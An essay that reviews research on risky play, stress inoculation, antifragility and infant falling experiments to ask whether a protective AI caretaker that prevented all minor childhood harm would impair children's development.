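# Protective AI Caretakers and the Developmental Value of Minor Harm

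## What a protective AI caretaker is and what counts as minor harm

A protective AI caretaker is an AI system that watches over a child and warns, blocks or steps in to prevent harm. It may be a monitor with an alarm, a mobile robot or a chatbot. Whether such a system would be good for a child depends partly on what, if anything, children would lose if it prevented all the falls, quarrels and failed attempts of an ordinary childhood.

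Suppose a four-year-old is halfway up a two-metre climbing frame, higher than she has ever been. A system with cameras and a mechanical arm is watching her. It can speak to her, call an adult, or reach out and stop her. If it does nothing, she will probably get to the top, but she may slip and bruise a knee, and she could conceivably break a wrist. What the system does depends on its harm-avoidance objective, the part of its goals or rules that requires it to prevent harm or not to cause it. An objective that counts every bruise as a failure favours stopping her.

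*The crying shame of robot nannies* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010) describes almost exactly this kind of machine. Childcare robots could already track children and alert adults when a child crossed a set perimeter. Sharkey and Sharkey expected later models to detect a child climbing on furniture to jump, warn her, and eventually take matches out of her hands or hold her back. They did not object to a robot stopping a child from running into traffic, but they worried that nobody could trust a robot to tell dangerous activities from harmless ones, and they imagined one that confiscates doughnuts to prevent obesity. In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012), they added that a straitjacket and a padded room would keep anyone physically safe, so a carer must owe more than safety. They argued that children need freedom to explore to develop normally.

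How much this matters depends on how much of a child's day the machine covers. In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won’t Do Much Psychological Damage*, Bryson replied to the Sharkeys that robots would more likely complement human care than replace it. If a system watches a child on the climbing frame for one afternoon a week, the child still has plenty of chances to fall elsewhere.

### Harm, risk and hazard

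Minor harm is a hurt or setback that heals or passes without treatment or lasting loss, such as a graze, a bruise, a lost game or a failed attempt. Serious harm is death, lasting damage, or an injury or distress that needs professional treatment. Families seem to make roughly the same distinction. *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* (Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues, 2026) reviewed interview studies in which people described scrapes and bruises as an expected part of play, distinct from injuries that need emergency care.

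A broken wrist is hard to classify. It counts as serious harm because it needs a doctor, but it usually heals well in a young child. Playground designers are more lenient. According to the introduction to BSI's *Playground equipment and surfacing* (2023), the British edition of the European playground standard, learning to cope with risk can lead to "bumps and bruises and even occasionally a broken limb". The standard aims first to prevent accidents that disable or kill, and second to lessen the serious consequences of other mishaps. A caretaker that drew the line at injuries that need a doctor would try to prevent every broken wrist, while one built around the playground standard would tolerate a few so that children could climb.

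A week of exclusion by friends is hard to classify for a different reason, because there is no single moment of harm and no physical injury to examine. If the friends relent and the child goes back to playing with them, the week was minor harm, however miserable. If she is still refusing to go to school a month later and needs a psychologist, it was serious. Such setbacks are relevant because an AI caretaker, especially a chatbot, may try to prevent them too. *Beyond Scraped Knees*, which draws on interviews with 11 parents and 17 children aged about five, counts not only physical risks but also social, emotional and cognitive ones, such as asking to join a game, risking ridicule or giving an answer that may be wrong.

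In both cases, the caretaker also has to act before anyone knows whether a harm will be minor or serious. The same slip from the same rung can cause a bruise or a fracture, and research on how height changes the odds has given inconsistent results. *Healthy childhood development through outdoor risky play*, a position statement of the Canadian Paediatric Society (Beaulieu and Beno, 2024), cites a New Zealand study that found no relation between equipment height and the frequency or severity of fractures. It also cites a systematic review that linked falls from equipment higher than 1.5 metres with higher odds of a fracture. A two-metre frame is above that height. The caretaker's designers therefore cannot tell it to ignore minor harm and guard only against serious harm. They have to decide how large a chance of a fracture is acceptable given the benefits of climbing. Playground professionals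 make such decisions with a risk-benefit assessment, a written judgement that weighs the benefits of an activity against its risks.

Writers on play distinguish "risk" from "hazard", though the words are near synonyms in ordinary speech. Beaulieu and Beno define a risk as a challenge that a child can recognise, evaluate and decide what to do about, such as how high to climb. They define a hazard as a danger that she cannot recognise or cannot manage, and their examples are a badly anchored slide and a rotten branch. *Unstructured outdoor play and risky play*, advice for parents from the Canadian injury-prevention organisation Parachute, gives the example of a broken railing. On the climbing frame, the height is a risk because the girl can see it and can climb down, while a loose bolt in the rung above her is a hazard.

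The same object can be a risk for one child and a hazard for another. A climbing frame is a hazard for a toddler who can get up it but doesn't know how to get down. Age is only a rough guide, and BSI states that the ability to handle risk depends on a user's skill rather than age. Social dangers may need separate treatment. The children in the *Beyond Scraped Knees* interviews were less aware of abstract risks than of concrete ones, so a five-year-old who can anticipate a fall may not anticipate a rejection. This is weak evidence because so few children were interviewed, but it suggests that a caretaker could not judge manageable risk in friendships the way it does on the playground.

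Beaulieu and Beno recommend that adults first remove or reduce the hazards and then supervise in a way that suits the child, which may mean letting her climb higher without restraining her. They still want an adult ready to intervene when play becomes dangerous. An AI caretaker that reported the loose bolt and let the girl climb would be following this advice.

### Risky play, risk competence and resilience

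Risky play is thrilling physical play with uncertainty and a chance of injury. Much of the research on it goes back to Ellen Sandseter, a Norwegian professor of early childhood education. Sandseter, Sando and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual Risk Management*, list eight categories, drawn from observations and interviews with children and nursery staff:

- play at great heights
- play at high speed
- play with dangerous tools, such as knives or saws
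- play near dangerous elements, such as water or fire
- rough-and-tumble play
- exploring alone, with a chance of getting lost
- play with impact, such as crashing a tricycle into a fence for fun
- vicarious risk, the thrill of watching another child do something frightening

The categories describe activities, but whether play is risky depends partly on how it feels to the child. A toddler jumping off a chair and an older child climbing several branches up a tree are both engaged in risky play if they find it exciting and difficult.

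Risk competence is the ability to manage risk. Sandseter and colleagues divide it into risk willingness, the emotional drive to seek and take a risk; risk assessment, the thinking used to judge it; and risk handling, the movements needed to take it successfully. The girl on the frame needs all three, because she has to want to go higher, judge whether the next rung is within reach, and shift her weight without losing her grip. A child can be strong in one and weak in another, so a child who judges distances well may still be too frightened to climb.

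In *A Norwegian Approach to Supporting Children's Risky Play*, Sandseter describes how her daughter learned to climb a tall pine. At five, the girl used a ladder to reach the lowest branch and stopped there. The next time she got to the second branch, and after months of play she got to the third. Eventually she reached the top, and her mother took a photograph and went back to painting a shed without waiting to see her come down. Sandseter mentions no falls. The story clearly illustrates competence growing through gradually harder practice, though one family's experience proves nothing about children in general.

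Resilience is recovering from, or functioning well after, a setback or stress. It overlaps with risk competence, but the two need separate evidence, because a child may be good at judging which branches will hold her and still be unable to cope with losing at cards. Overprotection means preventing or taking over challenges that a child could manage given their age and ability. Lifting a capable four-year-old off a climbing frame every time she reaches the third rung is overprotection, but grabbing a toddler at the edge of a pond is not.

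### What protection can take away

Arguments about protecting children often fail to distinguish between exposure to risk, making errors, and being hurt. Exposure means facing an uncertain situation that the child can perceive and weigh. An error is a misjudgement or failed move that runs its course, such as when a girl reaches for a rung that is too far away and falls. Hurt is the resulting pain or injury, in this case from hitting the ground. Different kinds of protection prevent different combinations of the three.

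| Protection at the climbing frame | Exposure to risk | Errors | Pain or injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the loose bolt | Remains | Remain | Only injuries caused by the bolt disappear |
| A soft surface underneath | Remains | Remain | Mostly disappears |
| An arm that catches her as she slips | Remains at first | Disappear | Disappears |
| A ban on climbing | Disappears | Disappear | Disappears |

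The girl still falls on a soft surface and learns that the rung was too far. The arm prevents the fall, and if it steadies her before her hand slips, she may never learn that she was about to fall. If it closes around her half a second after the slip, she still feels the mistake. Repeated catching may eventually remove exposure as well. A climb is risky partly because the climber believes she could fall, and a child whom the arm has caught twenty times has little reason to believe that.

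Warnings are harder to place in the table. Telling the child to use the rung on the left prevents the error by assessing the risk for her, leaving her only to handle it. Beaulieu and Beno recommend a different kind of prompt, such as asking a child how she plans to get down, which draws her attention to the problem without solving it.

The same distinction applies away from the playground. A chatbot that corrects a child's sum before she finishes it prevents the error. If it waits for the wrong answer and then consoles her, she still makes the error but is less upset by it. Correcting her early takes away an unassisted attempt, which is a try at a task in which nobody and nothing steps in before the outcome.

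### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The idea that children need a few bruises has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the pain of a graze is part of the lesson, so a child who climbed just as much and fell just as often, but never got hurt, would learn less. In the weak form, harm has no value of its own, but preventing all minor harm also prevents the practice that teaches. A child on the soft surface can still make the same attempts and errors, so she loses something only if the pain itself teaches, as the strong form holds.

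People easily shift between the weak and strong forms. In 12 of the studies that Ramsden and colleagues reviewed, parents and other caregivers described occasional injuries as good for children's learning, which comes close to the strong form. Beaulieu and Beno keep to the weak form. The benefits they list come from taking risks, and they object that safety measures have aimed to prevent all play-related injuries instead of concentrating on serious and fatal ones. Yet *Kids don't need bubble wrap*, Baldwin's local newspaper report on their statement, described "even getting hurt" as essential to healthy development.

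If the weak form is true, designers may be able to build a caretaker that keeps the practice and removes the pain. The strong form rules this out and implies that a good caretaker must sometimes stand by while a child gets hurt.

Others disagree with both and see injuries as only harmful. They think a child on a climbing frame learns from the climbing and gains nothing from a graze. Mortality figures support them. Sandseter and colleagues, who favour risky play, note that injuries remain the leading cause of child death in high-income countries. Children don't see injuries as simply good either. *Risky Play and Children's Safety* describes British focus groups in which 93 children aged 7 to 11 saw minor injuries as a sign that someone had taken risks, but too many as a sign of carelessness or clumsiness.

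Someone who thinks injuries are purely bad can still value practice, and so can accept the weak form as a statement about learning. The disagreement is over whether a machine can prevent the injuries without also taking away the practice. A rubber surface seems to do this easily, because it does nothing until the child lands on it. This seems much harder for a system that acts on predictions, because some of them will be wrong, and every false alarm ends an attempt that would have succeeded.

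### The lack of direct evidence

A short search of the research literature found no study that followed children in the care of a system that prevents all minor harm. In *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled research on robots as social partners, not as guards against injury. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of how AI affects thinking, feeling and behaviour, describes the long-term effect of AI on children's development as "a significant unanswered question". *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, a 2026 paper on early childhood, calls for longitudinal studies.

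Direct evidence is scarce, even leaving the AI aside. As Sandseter and colleagues point out, researchers cannot ethically push children into physical danger to see what they learn, or forbid a randomly chosen group to play freely. They use virtual reality instead. Children aged 7 to 10 put on a headset and cross streets, cross a river and balance on high playground equipment. A child hit by a virtual car is uninjured and gets another try. The project compares children's performance with their parents' reports of past experience, at a single point in time, so it can show whether experienced children manage risk better. But it does not vary whether mistakes hurt, so it cannot separate the strong form of the claim from the weak one.

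The evidence for or against a protective AI caretaker is indirect and comes from parents, playgrounds, laboratories and teaching software. Much of it concerns protection that has gaps. Anxious parents sometimes look away, and children who use the safest playgrounds can still get hurt at home. A caretaker that worked as intended would leave far fewer gaps, so its effects could fall outside the range observed so far.

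## Theories of how small harms could help a child develop

Because there is so little direct evidence, any forecast about a protective AI caretaker depends on a theory of what children get out of risky play. They might learn the limits of their bodies, lose fears they have outgrown, or get better at handling stress. According to a popular fourth idea, antifragility, children need stress as bones need load. If these theories are right about different parts of the experience, an AI caretaker could safely remove some parts but not others.

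### Learning what the body can do

The American psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the actions that a place makes possible for a particular body. A rung 60 centimetres away affords reaching for a tall six-year-old but not for a toddler. A child can't tell whether she can reach it from the rung alone, because that also depends on her arms, grip and balance, which change as she grows. She judges that she can reach it, stretches, and feels whether her hand closes on it easily, barely or not at all. The result corrects her next judgement, a process called calibration. Sandseter and colleagues likewise treat perception and action as intertwined, and they expect children with better motor skills to engage with risky places differently from clumsier children.

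If calibration is how children learn to judge risk, practice should make their judgements more accurate, at least for the kind of task they practise. *Children’s Risky Play from an Evolutionary Perspective* (Sandseter and Kennair, 2011) cites research in which six-year-olds overestimated their abilities more than eight-year-olds did. Sandseter and Kennair attribute part of the difference to experience and the rest to developing cognitive skills. But a comparison between ages can't show how much each contributes. A better test would compare children of the same age with very different amounts of practice. If the unpractised children judged their abilities just as well, calibration would explain little.

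Evidence that practice makes children bolder but no better at judging risk would also count against the theory. Some findings could be interpreted this way. Sandseter and Kennair report that children with more direct experience of a risky situation see it as less risky, and that older children expect milder injuries than younger ones. They think this is because children get better at managing the risk. But they also mention an explanation from Peterson and colleagues, that near misses and minor injuries desensitise children to the possibility of getting hurt, which would make them less careful. The most direct tests of calibration come from laboratory experiments in which infants meet slopes and gaps and sometimes fall.

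### Wearing down fear

Some childhood fears seem to arise without a bad experience. *Non-associative fear acquisition* (Poulton and Menzies, 2002) describes a study of 50 children aged three to eight with a phobia of water. Twenty-eight of the parents said their child had been afraid from the first contact, and only one recalled a frightening incident that started the fear. Poulton and Menzies argue that natural selection favoured children who feared long-standing dangers, such as heights and water, from the first encounter, and that experience mostly reduces these fears.

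Sandseter and Kennair proposed that risky play helps children outgrow their fears. A toddler's fear of heights keeps her away from ledges that she can't yet handle. As she grows stronger and better coordinated, she needs the fear less. The thrill of climbing draws her back to heights, she manages a little more each time, and the fear fades. Exposure therapy is similar in that patients gradually approach what they fear. If adults prevent the climbing, the fear may persist and become an anxiety disorder. Sandseter and Kennair therefore predict more anxiety in societies that stop children from taking risks in play.

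Studies have linked falls and other painful experiences with heights to less fear of heights, but they don't show that these experiences reduced the fear. Poulton and Menzies report a comparison of 54 students who feared heights with 54 who did not. Both groups had had bad experiences with heights about equally often, but the fearless students remembered more pain and fright from theirs. The Dunedin study, which followed New Zealand children to adulthood, also linked childhood falls with less fear of heights later. As Sandseter and Kennair acknowledge, fearlessness may have caused the falls, because a child who isn't afraid of heights climbs higher and falls further.

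They are also cautious about how much of risky play their theory explains. They see no clear fear-reducing effect in rough-and-tumble play, and they suspect that children whittle with knives because tools interest them. The thrill might be a by-product of other mental systems, or a leftover from ancestors who lived in trees, in which case preventing risky play might do no damage. One test of the theory is whether children who miss out on risky play become more fearful. The few studies that restricted children's running and climbing found that the children did more of it once they could, which shows an appetite for such play but not an effect on fear.

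In *Adventurous Play as a Mechanism for Reducing Risk for Childhood Anxiety*, Dodd and Lester (2021) extended the theory from phobias to anxiety in general. Suppose the girl on the climbing frame gets to the top. Her heart is racing and she isn't sure she can get down, but she does. On their model, she learns that a racing heart is harmless, that she can bear not knowing what will happen, and that she can cope when frightened. Psychologists have linked anxiety to lacking each of these beliefs. For instance, people high in "anxiety sensitivity" fear the bodily signs of fear, and people with "intolerance of uncertainty" find it hard to endure situations where they lack information.

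The links between anxiety and its supposed causes are better established than the claim that play changes those causes. Dodd and Lester cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies that tied intolerance of uncertainty to anxiety and worry in young people, but they knew of no study that had directly tested whether adventurous play reduces anxiety. They expect a small effect. They also warn that anxious children probably avoid adventurous play, so a correlation between such play and lower anxiety would be weak evidence that the play reduces anxiety. They want a randomised trial that gets one group of children to play more adventurously. If those children did play more adventurously but their anxiety and its supposed causes stayed the same, the model would be wrong. Clinical trials support exposure as a treatment for anxious children, but it may not prevent anxiety in children who are well.

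Any effect thrilling play has on fear can't depend on serious injury, because serious injury is rare. Dodd and Lester cite a rate of 0.15 to 0.17 medically treated injuries per 1,000 hours of active leisure among children aged 6 to 12. At that rate, a child who played actively for two hours every day would go eight or nine years on average between injuries that needed treatment, and most children would finish childhood with one or none.

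### Steeling and the squirrel monkeys

Steeling is the idea, associated with the British child psychiatrist Michael Rutter, that getting through a manageable stress makes a person more resistant to later ones. According to *A Salutogenic Perspective on Adverse Experiences*, this means people who have faced moderate adversity should function better than those who have faced none or a great deal. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, Seery, Holman and Silver draw on a related theory of "toughness" by the psychologist Richard Dienstbier. In his theory, when a stress of limited length rouses the body and the person copes and then recovers, the next stress seems more manageable, even if it is of a different kind. Steeling would be false if coping with one stress helped only with that stress, or if more stress always made people worse off.

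The best-known experiments are on squirrel monkeys. In *Prospective investigation of stress inoculation in young monkeys* (2004), Karen Parker's team at Stanford randomly assigned 20 young monkeys to intermittent stress or no stress between 17 and 27 weeks of age. The 11 stressed monkeys spent an hour a week away from their group. Two months later, in an unfamiliar cage with their mothers, they clung less, explored more, ate more and had lower stress hormone levels than the nine controls. At 50 weeks, they also explored and played more in a new wire box without their mothers.

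*Nonlinear relationship between early life stress exposure and subsequent resilience in monkeys* (Parker, Buckmaster and colleagues, 2019) compared different amounts of stress in 62 monkeys. Four of the five groups spent one hour a week away from home for ten weeks.

| Treatment | Monkeys | Stressors | Later anxiety, compared with undisturbed monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 20 | 0 | |
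| Away from the group, with mother | 10 | 1 | Lower |
| Away from the group and mother | 11 | 2 | Lower |
| Away from both, after an injection without a drug | 11 | 3 | Mostly no different |
| Away from both, after an injection of a sedative | 10 | 3 | No different |

Anxiety followed a J-shaped curve, falling with one or two stressors and rising again with three. The monkeys whose mothers stayed with them benefited too, which suggests that comfort during a stress need not cancel its value. The benefit mostly disappeared in the groups that had injections, the only groups in which the researchers deliberately added something painful. This result doesn't support the idea that pain helps, but it doesn't show that pain cancels steeling either, because an injection also involves handling and restraint, and any third stressor might have had the same effect.

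Parker and colleagues gave some of the young monkeys alprazolam, a sedative, to test whether the monkeys had to feel anxious in order to benefit. If they did, those that were calm during the separations should have gained nothing. They gained almost nothing, but so did monkeys injected without the drug, so the experiment couldn't answer the question. To avoid using more animals, Parker and colleagues also drew on earlier studies for the two groups that benefited, and raised the injected groups later. Differences between the batches could therefore account for part of the curve, although the undisturbed monkeys in each batch did not differ.

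Reviewers have broader doubts. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)* points out that a single team did the squirrel monkey studies and used some animals more than once. According to *Seeding Stress Resilience through Inoculation*, researchers have not yet agreed on a good animal model and use many different stressors. Ayash, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Stress inoculation in mice induces global resilience*, extended the idea to 72 mice, half of them trained, but the mice were all adult males, and one of the researchers, David Lyons, had also worked on the monkey studies. In rats, *Comparing the effects of infant maternal and sibling separation on adolescent behavior* found that in the groups with the mildest stress and most comfort, males became less anxious and females became more anxious. A caretaker that rationed out stress based on the monkey results might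 therefore harm some children.

An older experiment, which Seery and colleagues cite, suggests that stress may not be what helps. Susan Mineka and colleagues let some infant monkeys control the delivery of their food and water. These monkeys later showed less fear and explored more than monkeys without that control. If the benefit comes from a sense of mastery, a child could gain that sense by succeeding at difficult things without getting hurt.

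### The adversity curve in adults

Seery and colleagues looked for the same curve in people. They asked 2,398 American adults which of 37 kinds of bad event they had ever experienced, including assault, divorce, a parent's death and floods, and counted up to four instances of each. They followed most of these people for about two years. On average, people with more adversity were worse off. But the 194 people who reported no adversity had worse mental health and lower life satisfaction than people who reported a little, and those who reported two to four events tended to do best. People with some past adversity also seemed less affected by new misfortunes.

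The differences remained after adjustments for age, income, health and personality, although for general distress the difference between people with no adversity and people with a little was not significant when Seery and colleagues used the raw scores. They say that their data can't establish causation. The larger problem for an argument about grazes is that the study didn't count minor events such as a grazed knee or a lost game. Nearly 40% of the events it did count were bereavements. The 194 people with a score of zero may therefore have had thousands of minor hurts as children, so the study doesn't compare people who had ordinary childhood knocks with people who were shielded from them.

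Seery and colleagues also cite two findings closer to ordinary life. Children with moderate early adversity had a smaller hormonal response to stress in a laboratory than other children did. Young adults who had experienced stress at work as teenagers later coped better with stressful jobs. Neither study assigned stress at random, so sturdier people may have ended up in the middle group.

Later research on adults has been less favourable. *Lifetime Adversity in the Context of Monthly Adversity and Psychological Well-Being* (2022) followed 358 people aged 50 to 65 every month for two years. Those with more past adversity had larger increases in depression and anxiety in a bad month. The study found limited evidence of steeling, and only for life satisfaction. *Further exploring the impact of cumulative lifetime adversity on life satisfaction* (Bossert, Jayawickreme and colleagues, 2024) analysed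 data from 1,009 adults in three ways and found that how researchers measure adversity matters more than when the events happened. Because the curve depends so much on how adversity is measured, it is a poor guide to how much hardship to allow a child.

Survivorship bias is also a problem, because people who say that hardship made them strong are the ones who came through it, and those it killed or badly damaged can rarely give their own accounts. Seery and colleagues checked for a similar bias from participants dropping out of their study. About 83% stayed, people with more adversity were less likely to leave, and those with poor mental health at the start were no more likely to leave than others. But these checks cover only people who joined. The survey company recruited households by telephone, so it would have missed anyone whom an earlier disaster had killed or left homeless.

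These absences could produce some of the curve on their own. People who fared very badly after one terrible event may be missing from the one-event group, which would make that group look healthier, while nobody can be missing from the no-event group for that reason. The size of this effect is unknown. The monkey experiments avoid the problem because the analysis included all 62 animals. Stories about playgrounds don't avoid it, because adults who fondly remember falling out of trees are not a representative sample of the children who fell.

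### Antifragility

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, coined the word "antifragile" in his book *Antifragile* (2012) for things that gain from shocks, at least up to a point, as muscles do from exercise. Shocks break fragile things, such as a glass, and leave robust things, such as a rock, unchanged. In *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), the lawyer Greg Lukianoff and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt applied the idea to children and argued that protecting them from all adversity makes them weaker. They compared children's minds to the immune system and cited a trial in which 17% of infants kept away from peanuts developed a peanut allergy, compared with 3% of those who regularly ate peanut products.

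In this loose sense, antifragility names the benefit a child might get from falling off a climbing frame, but doesn't explain how the child gets it. Muscles grow because the body rebuilds fibres, and infants tolerate peanuts because their immune systems adapt. For a frightened or clumsy child, the process would have to be calibration, fear reduction, steeling or something that nobody has yet specified. The peanut trial also isn't an example of helpful harm, since it aimed to expose infants to a food without making them ill.

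Biologists have a similar term, hormesis, for cases where a small amount of something harmful is beneficial. Oshri, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening through adversity*, apply it to young people, but they too have to look elsewhere for the process behind it, in changes in how brain regions connect. The adversity they measure is threat, deprivation and unpredictability, which is very different from minor harm such as a bruised knee.

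Taleb's mathematical version does add something. He identifies antifragility with a convex response, one that curves upwards, so that variation around an average dose is better than the average dose itself. Let W(d) be a person's wellbeing after a dose d of adversity. The response is convex if doses of d − s and d + s give a higher average wellbeing than two doses of d:

[W(d − s) + W(d + s)] / 2 > W(d)

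Seery and colleagues fitted a curve that bends the other way, W(d) = a + bd − cd² with c positive, so the average on the left is lower than W(d) by cs². Two people with three bad events each would therefore do better on average than one person with none and another with six. By Taleb's test, people on this curve are fragile to variation, even though a little adversity appears to help them. He could reply that the response may curve upwards at very small doses, which a quadratic can't show because it bends only one way. But until someone finds that upward curve in children, antifragility gives a designer no reason to prefer irregular shocks to steady, manageable challenges.

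### Whether the benefit needs the hurt

None of the mechanisms clearly requires an injury. Calibration requires errors that the child can notice. Fear reduction requires her to face something frightening and find that she can manage it. Steeling requires stress with time to recover, but the monkeys' stress came from spending an hour away from home, and losing a game might help a child as much as a graze would.

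The best argument for pain is that it teaches a child how serious a mistake can be. A girl who falls only on rubber may learn that falling is harmless, and then try a reach that is too long for her above concrete. A graze would correct her, but a fright, a hard landing that doesn't injure her, or an adult who explains the difference between rubber and concrete might do so too. No evidence on calibration shows that pain works better than these.

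A caretaker's actions may therefore matter more than how many bruises it prevents. If the theories are correct, they imply roughly the following for the girl on the frame.

| What the caretaker does | Calibration | Fear reduction | Steeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a soft surface underneath | Continues, but falls may seem too cheap | Continues while the height frightens her | Continues while the climb is stressful |
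| Catches her after she slips | Continues if she feels the slip | Weakens if she relies on the arm | Weakens as she comes to expect rescue |
| Steadies her before she slips | Mostly stops | Weakens if she relies on the arm | Weakens as the climb gets easier |
| Forbids climbing | Stops | Stops | Stops, unless other stresses replace it |

A mechanical arm that catches a child whenever she falls might unexpectedly keep her afraid of heights. Sandseter and Kennair compare risky play to therapy in which patients give up their "safety behaviours", the things they do to feel protected, such as gripping a handrail. A patient who never lets go can believe that the handrail saved her, and stay afraid. A girl who climbs every day within reach of the arm might likewise conclude that heights are safe only when it is there. She would then still be frightened on an ordinary tree, despite having climbed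 so often without getting hurt.

Her own control over the climb may help to prevent this. *Risky Outdoor Play and Adventure Education in Nature* (Gray, Down and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and concluded that the benefits depend on children's agency and autonomy. All 40 reported positive associations, so disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Still, the conclusion fits Mineka's results with monkeys. Researchers could test it by letting some children decide when the arm is switched on, leaving it on permanently for others, and then comparing how both groups climb without the arm.

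## Laboratory experiments on falling and judging risk

Toddlers fall about 17 times an hour, so if children learn their limits by calibration, toddlers should be learning almost constantly. Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, has done much of the research on what children learn from falling. Her team filmed 138 infants aged 13 to 19 months in a laboratory playroom and recorded 563 falls. The infants fussed after only 4% of the falls and were playing again within seconds. Adults showed concern after 8%.

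Parents reported that only a third of the infants had ever had a notable fall at home, and that 2% had needed medical attention. An AI caretaker told to prevent every fall would therefore have to intervene about 17 times an hour, nearly always to stop a fall that neither the child nor her parents would have minded.

### Why an infant's fall costs so little

Infants are short, light and slow. Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Walking and falling*, put the energy of an infant's fall at one-eighteenth of what it would be if infants were as big and walked as fast as adults. Size alone can produce a gap about that large. A fall releases energy equal to mgh, where m is the person's mass, g is gravity and h is how far their centre of mass drops. That is about 34 joules for a 10-kilogram toddler whose centre of mass drops 35 centimetres, and about 617 joules for a 70-kilogram adult whose centre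 of mass drops 90 centimetres.

Infants are also good at falling. They take quick steps to recover, grab furniture, bend their knees and put out their hands. They mostly land on their hands, legs or bottoms, and when the head hits the floor, other parts of the body have usually absorbed some of the impact. Cole and Adolph suggest that infancy may be arranged so that movement errors have trivial consequences.

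This applies to a child who topples over on the floor, but not to one who falls from a height. *Mechanisms and Severity of Injuries in Infants and Children &lt;2 Years*, which covers 30 years of patients at a European trauma centre, attributes 77.9% of injuries to falls. Among infants under 12 months, 72.1% of the falls caused at least a mild head injury. These figures overstate the usual danger of falls, because children who get up and carry on aren't taken to a trauma centre. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the older children most often fell off furniture, while the infants most often fell because an adult dropped them or tripped while carrying them. A caretaker could prevent falls from an adult's arms without taking away any practice at walking.

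### What infants learn from falling

The playroom falls had no visible effect on what the infants did next. They moved around as much as before and went back to the toys and raised surfaces involved in their falls. This seems to count against calibration, since we might expect a child who was learning from her mistakes to avoid repeating them.

Ossmy and colleagues argue that toddlers don't avoid places where they have fallen because the place usually has little to do with the fall. Most falls happen because a toddler's legs are weak, she loses her balance when she turns her head, or she trips over her own feet. A toddler whose legs give way beside the sofa would be wrong to conclude that the sofa is dangerous, and if she avoided every place where she had fallen, she would soon have few places left to walk.

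Another possibility is that falls teach toddlers very little. Infants take thousands of steps an hour, in every direction, and may learn mainly from the steps that work. If so, falls are only a by-product of practice, and it matters that they are minor because a toddler who is hurt or frightened may stop practising. A machine that prevented falls without changing the practice would then do no harm. Such a machine would be hard to build, though, because holding a toddler upright also does some of her balancing for her. Experiments on robotic guidance address this problem more directly.

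Falls teach caution when they keep happening at the same recognisable place. In *Learning from falling*, Joh and Adolph (2006) built a walkway with a soft foam pit marked to look different from the solid floor. Adults and children aged 15 to 39 months walked onto the foam and fell. Children in every age group needed several falls before they learned to avoid falling, although more of the older ones learned from a single fall, as adults did. Once they had learned, they explored the foam more and found other ways to cross. The falls did the children almost no harm, and few showed distress.

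Not every infant responds this way. In *Pitfall or pratfall*, Han, Cole and colleagues (2023) repeatedly tested infants between the ages of 10.5 and 15 months, as they went from crawling to walking. At each session, adults encouraged the infants to cross a foam pit on some trials and a rigid platform on others. Some infants consistently avoided falling, while others fell session after session. Han and colleagues compared each infant's behaviour at the pit with its behaviour on the platform and found that even the repeat fallers had learned something at every session. They treated the falls as harmless, which was correct on foam.

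The avoiders learned more in one respect, improving from one session to the next and carrying some of their caution over from crawling to walking, while the repeat fallers did neither. Both groups fell into the same foam, so the difference lay in how the infants reacted, not in how much the fall hurt. The avoiders did treat falling as aversive, which someone could cite as evidence that infants need mistakes to be unpleasant to learn from them. But the infants sorted themselves into the two groups, and those who disliked falling may have been more attentive or better coordinated from the start. A stronger test would randomly assign infants to softer or firmer landings, none firm enough to injure, and then compare how well they recognised a new pit.

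### Warnings at the edge of a drop

An AI caretaker could try to prevent these falls by warning the child. An experiment with a "visual cliff", an apparent 30-centimetre drop covered with safety glass, suggested that warnings might work even before a child can talk. When mothers made a happy face, 74% of the 12-month-old infants crawled across the glass, but when they made a fearful face, none did.

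Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, are sceptical of this result. Eleven of the 17 infants who saw a fearful face went past the edge before turning back. The glass held them up, but at a real drop they would have fallen as soon as they put their hands over the brink. Karasik and colleagues therefore built a drop with no glass. Its height ranged from 1 centimetre to 90, which is taller than the infants, and an experimenter walked alongside to catch anyone who fell.

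To find the highest drop that each infant could usually manage by crawling or walking, the researchers raised the drop by 3 centimetres after each safe descent and lowered it by 2 after two failures or refusals. They then tested the infant at that height, 6 centimetres below it, 6 centimetres above it, and at 1 and 90 centimetres. For half of the test, the infant's mother stood on the far side and encouraged the infant, and for the other half, she tried to stop the infant.

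| Infants | Number | Average experience | Average limit | Attempts at the 90 cm drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month-old crawlers | 11 | 4.3 months of crawling | 12.0 cm | Rare |
| 12-month-old walkers | 10 | 1.4 months of walking | 5.4 cm | 45% when encouraged, 30% when discouraged |
| 18-month-old walkers | 9 | 5.4 months of walking | 16.1 cm | Rare |

The new walkers regularly stepped off a drop taller than themselves, and their mothers' warnings only partly restrained them. On drops 6 centimetres beyond their limit, the warnings made no measurable difference. The new walkers tried to walk over the edge on 55% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and 64% when their mothers told them not to. There were only ten new walkers, and each had just one or two tries at each height with each message. But in an earlier experiment, new walkers also went over the edge of an impossibly steep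 50-degree slope on more than half the trials in which their mothers discouraged them.

Age can't explain the difference, because the crawlers who refused to go over were as old as the walkers who stepped off. The new walkers had started crawling about three and a half months before the test, and about two months before they began to walk, so they had probably encountered edges before. That experience didn't help them once they stood up. This fits calibration well, since a child who learns her limits while crawling learns little about what she can do on two feet. It also suggests a caretaker shouldn't assume that a child who is careful on foot will be careful on her first bicycle.

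All three groups of infants did notice the warnings, hesitating almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them. The experienced walkers followed the advice only at the edge of their ability, where they were presumably least sure of themselves. They ignored it at the 1-centimetre step, which was obviously safe, and refused to walk off the highest drops even when their mothers called them. In another experiment, 18-month-olds wearing slippery Teflon-soled shoes took their mothers' advice on gentle slopes too. Karasik and colleagues think that new walkers don't realise that they don't know what to do. Experience seems to teach children when they need advice, and warnings are of little use to them before then.

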